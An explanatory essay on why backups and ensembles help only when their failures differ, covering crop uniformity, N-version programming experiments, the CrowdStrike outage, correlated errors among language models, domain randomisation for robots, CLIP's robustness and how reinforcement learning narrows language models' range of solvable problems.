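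Differences protect against a disturbance only if they affect how members respond to it. The many inbred lines in American corn did nothing to stop race T, because its toxin attacked a protein they all shared. American chestnut trees were genetically varied too, but a fungus from abroad virtually destroyed the species in the twentieth century because hardly any trees could resist it. The National Academies regard such cases as unusual, and also point out that uniformity alone does not make a crop vulnerable, since a uniform crop may be uniformly resistant.

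Resistance can also stop working. In parts of Asia, breeders added a gene to rice that made it resistant to an insect called the brown planthopper, but planthoppers that could overcome the gene soon became common. Much the same happened when breeders added a second gene and then a third. Each new variety covered large areas, so any planthopper that could feed on it had an enormous supply of food. A mixture of varieties is harder to overcome, because an insect or fungus that overcomes one variety must still overcome the others.

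A measure of similarity can sometimes identify the populations most at risk from an unknown disease, although nobody can measure how well a population's variety will protect it. In the 1970s the bean researcher M. W. Adams compared American dry beans on 36 chemical and agricultural traits, and combined the results with the area planted with each variety. He concluded that pinto beans were most at risk of an epidemic, especially in Colorado and Wyoming. Within five growing seasons, a rust fungus had struck the pinto fields there, and yields in the region fell by 25% to 50% in 1981 and 1982. Most pinto farmers had kept planting the susceptible varieties until the epidemic arrived. This is a single successful prediction, and the National Academies caution that genetic similarity does not show which unknown pests a crop will be susceptible to.

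## Why backups help only when they fail differently

A backup is useful only if it still works when the original has failed, unlike the generators that the 2011 tsunami flooded. Its overall failure rate therefore matters less than how often it fails at the same time as the original.

### Copies and substitutes

A backup can be an identical copy, which engineers call redundancy in the strict sense. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, describe another kind, degeneracy, in which parts with different structures can do the same job. They find it throughout biology, from genes to populations. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, compares redundancy to a boat with two engines and degeneracy to a boat with sails and oars. Contaminated fuel could stop both engines, but the oars still work when there is no wind for the sails.

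The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can often make what it needs by more than one chemical route. *Biological robustness* (Whitacre, 2012) describes a simulation in which Edwards and Palsson removed 48 of the bacterium's central reactions, one at a time. Only seven were essential for growth. The simulation's predictions matched laboratory results in 86% of cases.

Identical copies protect well against wear and accidents that affect one part at a time, but not against a design flaw, because every copy has it.

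### Networked buffering

Many biological parts have more than one function, and their functions overlap only partly. Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Networked buffering*, argue that spare capacity in one part of such a system can make up for a shortage in an unrelated part. Suppose that a clinic has four jobs and four members of staff, who can each do two of the jobs. The staff could have overlapping skills or come in matched pairs:

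| | Overlapping skills | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | X-rays, ultrasound | X-rays, ultrasound |
| Ben | Ultrasound, blood tests | X-rays, ultrasound |
| Carla | Blood tests, reception | Blood tests, reception |
| Dan | Reception, X-rays | Blood tests, reception |

In both teams, two people can do each job. One morning nobody needs an X-ray, but reception needs two people. In the overlapping team, Ana moves from X-rays to ultrasound, Ben moves from ultrasound to blood tests, and Carla leaves blood tests to join Dan at reception. Ana cannot work at reception, but her move frees Carla to go there. In the team of matched pairs, Carla and Dan have three people's work to do, while either Ana or Ben has nothing to do.

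There are 19 ways to divide four people's work among the four jobs with no more than two people at any one job. The overlapping team can handle 15 of them and the matched pairs only nine. But overlap is not always better. If the clinic needs two people for X-rays and two at reception, only the matched pairs can cover both, because Ben, on the overlapping team, can do neither job.

Whitacre and Bender simulated systems of proteins, each able to bind to at most two kinds of target. In some systems the proteins came in groups with identical abilities, and in others their abilities overlapped only partly. The systems with partial overlap coped better with changes in their surroundings and could lose more combinations of genes without failing. This advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed a protein to respond only if it shared a function with one that had been lost. The advantage therefore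 came from chains of reassignment like the one in the clinic.

The simulated proteins can change roles easily, so the result is a favourable case. Whitacre and Bender expect the mechanism to work only where parts respond quickly compared with the disturbance. It also does not protect against anything that disables all the parts together, such as an infection that keeps all four members of staff at home.

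### Three programs and a vote

A computer program does not wear out, so a second copy gives the same wrong answer to the same input. A useful backup has to be a different program that does the same job. In N-version programming, separate programmers or teams write N programs from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

Suppose that three such programs each fail on 1% of inputs, and that the vote fails whenever at least two of them do. If they fail independently, the probability that the vote fails is

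3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

If the three programs fail independently, the vote fails on about 0.03% of inputs, roughly one thirty-fourth of the failure rate of a single program. Now suppose that half of each program's failures occur on inputs where all three fail. These inputs make up 0.5% of the total, and the vote fails on all of them. Coincidences among the remaining failures add less than 0.01 percentage points, so the vote's failure rate is about 0.5%, some 17 times higher than with independent failures.

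| Share of each program's failures that all the programs have in common | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.039% | 0.011% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Going from three programs to five reduces the failure rate thirtyfold if the programs fail independently, but hardly at all if half of their failures are shared. If even 1% are shared, the five-program system fails about 11 times as often as it would with independent failures.

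Backups can also lead people to use worse parts. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, calls this the paradox of robustness. Computer hard drives used to be expensive partly because they had to be reliable. Once designers began to spread copies of the data over several disks, they could choose cheaper disks that failed more often. This is safe as long as the disks fail independently. But suppose a company replaces one program that fails on 1% of inputs with a majority vote among three cheap ones that each fail on 3%. The vote fails on 0.26% of inputs if the failures are independent. If all three programs share half of their failures, it fails on 1.57%, so the company would have done better to keep the single program.

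### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. The question mattered in practice because the Airbus A310 already used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals. Some advocates thought that voting among several programs would make it safe to use less reliable ones, and someone had suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

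Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To be accepted, each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

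Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on about 127. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

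Programs from different universities also failed together. One from Virginia and one from Irvine both failed on 325 inputs. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about two.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line.

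Voting still made the system much more reliable. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, about 18 times lower. But an engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have predicted, from the published failure counts, a rate of about 0.000001 for groups of three, more than 600 times lower than for single programs.

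#### Objections and reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. In the passages that Knight and Leveson quote, the critics object that the programmers were students working alone on a small problem, with no required development method and too little testing. Avizienis and two colleagues had run their own experiment, with paid two-person teams and strict rules on communication. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

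Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also argued against counting identical faults, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group tested this on 20 programs developed by a method much like the critics' own, and also rejected independence.

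This second result is the best answer to the charge that careless programming explained the first. The objection about size is harder to dismiss, but the critics' experiment also used programs that were tiny by industrial standards. Professional programmers might also make different mistakes from students. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none, but that is one case. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used, and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

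### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for a specification that would fail on the input x. The probability that a randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ over all inputs, E[θ]. If two programs are chosen separately, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

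E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise the programs fail together more often than that. Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no trouble, while 30% of programs fail on each of the rest. A program then fails on 0.3% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0009% of inputs, but they do so on 0.09%, which is 100 times as many.

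Knight and Leveson's students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, as this explanation would predict.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a program fails on 0.02% of inputs on average, and a designer wants a majority vote among several programs to fail less than once in a billion inputs. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 are needed with the variation in difficulty between inputs that Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

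Adding programs to a majority vote can make a system less reliable on inputs that most programs get wrong, while making it more reliable on the others. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a vote among three fails 64.8% of the time, and a vote among more programs fails even more often.

The formula gives an average over programs chosen at random. Particular programs can fail together less often than independent ones would if they fail on different inputs. For example, if three programs each failed on a separate 1% of inputs, no two would fail together, so the majority would always be right. Knight and Leveson suggest that designers look for ways programs might fail together, as hardware engineers do, because developing programs separately may not make them different enough.

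Testing cannot establish whether backups fail independently in the most critical systems. The US aviation regulator's standard for these systems is no more than one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at this level. Testing whether two programs fail together that rarely would take about as long as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

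### One component in millions of machines

Sometimes machines fail together because they contain the same component. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. They included many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

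CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A second server did not protect an organisation if that server also ran Falcon on Windows and had received the update. Mac and Linux computers did not crash, even if they had CrowdStrike's software.

The affected organisations had little else in common and used many different programs, much as American corn in 1970 had varied genes but shared one vulnerable trait. An organisation could have found the weakness without predicting this particular fault by asking which single component could stop both its main system and its backup. But using two security products would have cost more and given staff two products to maintain, and either could have had its own faults.

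### Ensembles of models

Developers of machine-learning models often combine several of them into an ensemble and use their average answer or a majority vote. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), gave an exact formula for the benefit of averaging. If fᵢ is the prediction of model i, f̄ is the average prediction and y is the right answer, then

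(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error is the models' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance of their predictions from the average prediction, f̄. Suppose three models predict temperatures of 18, 21 and 24 degrees and the true temperature is 20. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their average prediction is 21, so their disagreement is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6 and the ensemble's squared error is 7 − 6 = 1. If all three models predicted about 22.6 degrees, their average squared error would also be about 7, but they wouldn't disagree, so the ensemble would be no better than any one of them.

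Disagreement cannot be negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never higher than its members' average. It can be higher than the best member's, though, and making the members disagree more does not help if it also makes them much less accurate. If the third model predicted 30 degrees instead of 24, the disagreement would rise from 6 to 26, but the average squared error would rise from 7 to 35. The ensemble's squared error would then be 9, compared with 1 for the model that predicted 21.

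The formula is exact for averages and squared errors. It does not apply directly to votes, but voting also helps only if some models are right when others are wrong.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Writing several versions of a program used to be very expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made code so much cheaper to produce that people are experimenting with multiple versions again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may vary little. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that code from a language model varied less than the code it was trained on, and that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not solve the problem (discussed in Kim, Garg and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). The obvious alternative is to use several models, but this helps only if their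 errors differ.

Kim and colleagues examined the errors of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. They looked at cases where two models were both wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Collection of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

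More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts an agreement rate of about 52% for two models each one standard deviation less accurate than average, and about 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues, that paper also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

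Models also resemble each other where there is no single right answer. Kim and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave creative tasks to people and language models, and found that the models' responses were much more alike than the people's. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Someone who consults several models for new ideas may therefore get few of them, even if none of the answers is wrong.

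*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the gap between 84.3% and 98.4% to shared errors, and concludes that the models collectively produce the right answers but voting cannot recover them.

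The 87% is strong evidence of shared errors, but the other figures are less clear. A vote can do worse than the best model because weaker models' votes count equally. And if 15 people guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% is not evidence of much collective knowledge among the models.

### What makes models alike

Models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text, have the same architecture (the internal design of the network), or learned from each other's answers. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on errors between models with the same developer or a similar size. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture was associated with about eight percentage points more agreement, and a shared developer with about seven. These are correlations, so they do not show how much each factor contributes.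 For instance, models from one developer probably share training data as well as design.

Models may be connected in ways that are not public. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. One might be derived from the other, or they might have a common source, but it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had already grouped models by similarities in their wrong answers.

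Eckhardt and Lee's explanation applies here too. If a question has a wrong option that looks right, models with nothing in common may all choose it, just as separate programmers forgot the same angle. The Colombian paper reports that such options often caused the errors its models shared. This could also help explain why better models agree more on their errors, because the questions they still get wrong may be mainly the misleading ones.

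Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions. If a model has 40% of its answers marked wrong, most of those are real mistakes, but if it has only 5% marked wrong, up to two-fifths of those could be correct. Two accurate models would give the same answers to those questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues' results therefore show that models' apparent errors are alike, but not how much of this comes from how developers build the models and how much from the questions.

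### When agreement is harmless

Models often agree simply because both are right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions. Kim and colleagues therefore counted only cases where both models were wrong.

Shared errors are harder to tell apart from shared correct answers when people dispute what the right answer is. Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which 20 employers ranked the same applicants for the same kind of job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many models may have made the same mistake about some of those applicants, but others may have been unsuited to the job. If every employer judged perfectly,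 all 20 would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview.

As models improve, a second model can become less useful as a check on the first, even though both make fewer mistakes. In an invented example, two older models are each wrong on 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3% of all questions. Two newer models are each wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer on 3.2%. Someone who uses one model and investigates only when the other disagrees will miss 10% of the older model's errors but 64% of the newer model's.

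Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to mark the answers of others. The marker accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They recommend checking each pair of marker and model against questions whose right answers are known.

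## Training machine-learning models on varied conditions

Voting does not help when several models have learned the same misleading cue, but developers can try to stop a model from relying on such cues by varying the conditions in its training data.

### Why variation discourages shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, so the model relies most on the cues that best predict the answer across all the training data. A cue that works in only some training conditions is less accurate on average, so the model can come to rely more on a cue that works in all of them.

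Suppose a model for diagnosing pneumonia can use two features of an X-ray (the percentages here are invented). A shadow on the lung gives the right answer 80% of the time in every hospital. A mark from a portable X-ray machine gives the right answer 95% of the time in hospital A, where staff use that machine mainly for very ill patients. In hospital B, staff use whichever machine is free, so the mark gives the right answer only half the time.

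| Share of training images from hospital B | Accuracy of the mark | Accuracy of the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% |
| 20% | 86% | 80% |
| One third | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 80% |

If all the training images come from hospital A, the best model follows the mark. If more than a third come from hospital B, the best model follows the shadow whenever the two disagree, provided that their errors are independent. At another hospital, where staff use the portable machine mainly for minor injuries, the mark might be right only 20% of the time, while the shadow would still be right 80%.

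If training minimises the average error, a few images from hospital B are not enough to make the model use the shadow. Developers can instead train the model to do as well as possible in the hospital where it does worst. This favours the shadow however few images come from B, because the mark's worst result is 50%. But a model that can tell the hospitals apart, perhaps from the borders of the images, can use the mark in A and the shadow in B. If each hospital supplied half the images, this model would be right 87.5% of the time, but it would still fail in a new hospital whose images looked like A's. Training on varied hospitals also doesn't stop a model from relying on a cue that works in all of them and nowhere else.

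### Domain randomisation

In a simulator, developers can break a misleading link on purpose by setting the irrelevant property at random. This is domain randomisation. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes each image as o(x, e), where x stands for the relevant properties, such as an object's position, and e for the irrelevant ones, such as its texture. Training minimises the average of

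l(o(x, e), y)

over random values of x and e, where y is the right answer and l is the penalty for the model's error. If y does not depend on e, this encourages the model to make predictions that ignore e.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the method to train a network that locates an object on a table from one webcam image. The training images were simulated, which made them easy to produce and gave the object's exact position in each. For each image, a program drew random values for the lighting, the camera's position and angle, the texture of every surface, and the number and shape of other objects on the table, then rendered the scene. Training adjusted the network to reduce the distance between its estimate and the object's true position.

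The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. Colour therefore did not indicate which object was the target, so the network had to use size and shape. Tobin and colleagues hypothesised that with enough variation in the simulator, the network would handle real images as just another variation.

On 480 real images of eight different shapes, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. This was accurate enough for a robot to pick up objects from a cluttered table. The worst average error was 3.2 cm, for a tetrahedron partly hidden behind another object. The error for the same tetrahedron was 0.8 cm when it was alone on the table.

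The ranges still depend on what people expect the real world to be like. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers usually start by building and calibrating a simulator close to the real system, so that random variation can cover the remaining differences. The ranges leave out anything held constant, such as the height of the table in Tobin and colleagues' work.

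### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the choice of ranges for a robot with a single five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so learning was needed only for vision and for manipulating the cube without dropping it.

The simulator draws each physical property from between a lower and an upper bound. Both bounds start at the value measured on the real hand, so there is no variation at first. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

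1. It picks one property, sets it to one of its bounds and draws the others at random from their current ranges.
2. It runs the policy, the network that chooses the hand's movements, and records how many moves succeed.
3. When it has enough results for that bound, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves the bound outwards, and if the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the bound inwards.

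Other runs set every property at random and supply training data. The ranges widen only as the policy learns to cope with them. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

Akkaya and colleagues first tested the method on an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of requested positions, up to 50 in a row. They trained two policies for the same time with the same settings, one with ranges chosen by hand and the other with ranges set automatically. The policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in the simulator, averaging 42.5 successes against 40.5, but much worse on the real hand, averaging 2.7 against 13.3.

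The vision network showed the same pattern more clearly. Randomisation raised its average error in estimating the cube's orientation from 4 to 6.5 degrees on simulated images, but reduced it from 129 to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

To solve the hardest scrambles of a Rubik's cube, the hand had to make 43 successful moves without dropping it, consisting of 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand:

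| Ranges and training | How the system sensed the faces' angles | Average successful moves | Trials reaching half (22 moves) | Trials reaching all 43 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
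| Automatic, months, widest ranges | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best result, 20%, is two successes in ten trials, and the hand never completed the full sequence with cameras alone. Almost all scrambles need fewer turns than this one, so the hand's success rate on a typical cube would probably be higher. The policies that trained for months also used more computing power, so the table does not show how much of their advantage came from wider ranges. The block experiment is better evidence of the effect of wider ranges.

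#### Disturbances outside the training

Akkaya and colleagues then disturbed the real hand in ways they had not simulated. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still turned and flipped the cube several times under each condition. They did not measure its success rate, so the amount of function it lost is unknown.

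Some of these disturbances partly resembled conditions in the policy's training. A glove, for example, changes friction and the shape of the surface. Training never simulated a glove, but it varied friction and geometry, so the glove's effects may have fallen within the trained ranges.

The policy, which had a memory, also adapted during a trial. In simulation, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about four seconds. When the researchers erased its memory, it slowed down again. When they disabled a random joint partway through, failures became much more common and then gradually declined, although the policy never did as well as with an undamaged hand.

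Adapting to a property in this way and learning to ignore it are different kinds of protection. A robot can ignore an object's colour, but it has to grip a large cube differently from a small one. After a few seconds of handling, Akkaya and colleagues could work out the simulated cube's size from the policy's memory with more than 80% accuracy, although they had not explicitly trained the policy to record it.

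#### Robots trained on real variation

By 2025, roboticists were supplementing random simulation with more data from real robots. In *ASAP*, He, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation, recorded how the real robot's movements differed, and used the recordings to correct the simulator before training further. The robot then followed the intended movements more closely than with domain randomisation alone. Correcting the simulator reduces the need to train on wide ranges of conditions, but only for differences that show up in the recordings.

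For *π0.5*, the company Physical Intelligence (2025) got its variation from about 100 real homes. It trained a model on data from these homes, from other robots and from the web, and the model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Its performance improved with the number of training homes. The company had to collect data in many kitchens so that it would not need to list the ways in which kitchens differ.

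### Why CLIP was more robust

The web supplies far more variation than a robotics company can collect. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared it with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, yet the two did equally well on its ordinary test:

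| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected in a similar way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs chosen because a similar network had failed on them | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because the choice of photographs was bound to lower the accuracy of a network like ResNet-101. The other rows still show a large gain in effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

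CLIP differed from ResNet-101 in the amount and source of its data, its use of captions and its training method, so this comparison could not show what had caused the gain. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). For example, they recovered the original captions of more than 400,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a model on the photographs and captions using CLIP's method. The model was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet models. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more varied training images, and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

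Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six sources of captioned images in *Quality Not Quantity* and found that no source gave the most robust model for every kind of shift. A model trained on a mixture of sources was usually less robust than one trained on the best source alone, because the weaker sources diluted the best one. A developer who adds data to make a collection more varied may therefore make the model less robust to the shift that matters.

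### Learning something general or having covered the case

Varied training data could make CLIP robust in two ways. CLIP might learn features that also work on kinds of image absent from its training data. Or the training data might already include the kinds of image used in the tests, in which case sketches would be a distribution shift for ResNet-101 but not for CLIP. Either would produce the scores in the table, but only general features would help with a kind of image that is missing from the web.

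Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP's robustness comes mainly from training images that resemble the test images. They took LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, and deleted the images most similar to the test sets until the rest were no more similar to those sets than ImageNet is. Models trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests, but their overall performance stayed high, so near-copies of the test images could not explain most of CLIP's robustness.

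This left many other sketches and paintings in the training data. In a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated LAION's natural photographs from its drawings, paintings and other renditions. Models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions than models trained on both. Much of CLIP's success with renditions therefore came from training on other renditions.

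The two results are compatible. CLIP does much better on test pictures whose style appeared in its training data, even when that data contained no near-duplicates of them.

Coverage is still useful protection, because training data may include conditions that developers never thought of. If a hospital model's training data happen to include a certain kind of poor lighting, for example, the model may cope with it. But it is hard to know what the data cover. Researchers could be fairly sure that ImageNet's training data didn't include sketches, but a training set of hundreds of millions of web images may already include the kind of image they want to use as a test of something new.

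### How training on one score can narrow a model

A model that has gained robustness from varied data can lose some of it in later training. When Radford and colleagues fitted CLIP's features to ImageNet's training examples, CLIP's accuracy on the ordinary test rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) use the term "relative robustness" for the change a modification causes in a model's accuracy under a shift, which was slightly negative here.

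Researchers have studied a similar narrowing in language models that learn to solve problems by reinforcement learning. In the usual arrangement, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely. It aims to increase pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

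pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and its average pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers its success rate on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45%, but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In one training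 run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve. The base model and the trained model each got 25 of these right, with at least one valid solution for 24 and 23 of them respectively. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

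Part of the cause is that the model's answers become less varied. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output more random until it was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems when given many attempts. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, training had increased the differences in difficulty between problems. There were now more problems that the model was almost certain to solve and more that it was certain to fail, so repeated attempts became less useful as backups for each other.

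### Can reinforcement learning also widen the range?

Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but do not teach it new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) qualified this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, where they followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

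They blame how training distributes effort across problems. The model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, so pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it keeps narrowing the model towards the solutions it already produces most often. In their main experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two difficult tests from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have preserved most of the benefit with a smaller drop in pass@256.

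Under a common training method, a model learns nothing from problems it fails on all eight attempts, though these are the problems that could extend its range. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the method compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, the average is also zero, so the model has no difference to learn from.

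Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a negative mark, so that training made it less likely and left more probability for other answers. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. They then developed a method that gives most weight to such problems. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four tests, but on some it raised pass@1 by less than ordinary training did. On a set of Olympiad problems, for instance, pass@1 was 37.1% with their method and 39.6% with a standard one.

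Cai and colleagues used a teacher to supply the missing successes. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions contained information that the model did not have, so this result does not show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends the range of problems a model can solve.

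#### Longer training

Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon. A 2025 project called ProRL trained for many more steps on a wider variety of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model that limits how far training can drift. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL extended the range of solvable problems on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but plateaued on others.

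*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also reports that, after training had apparently stopped helping, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Higher accuracy does not by itself mean that a model can solve a wider range of problems. In a separate test in the same paper, the base model had 64 attempts at each of 29 problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning, and it solved all 29.

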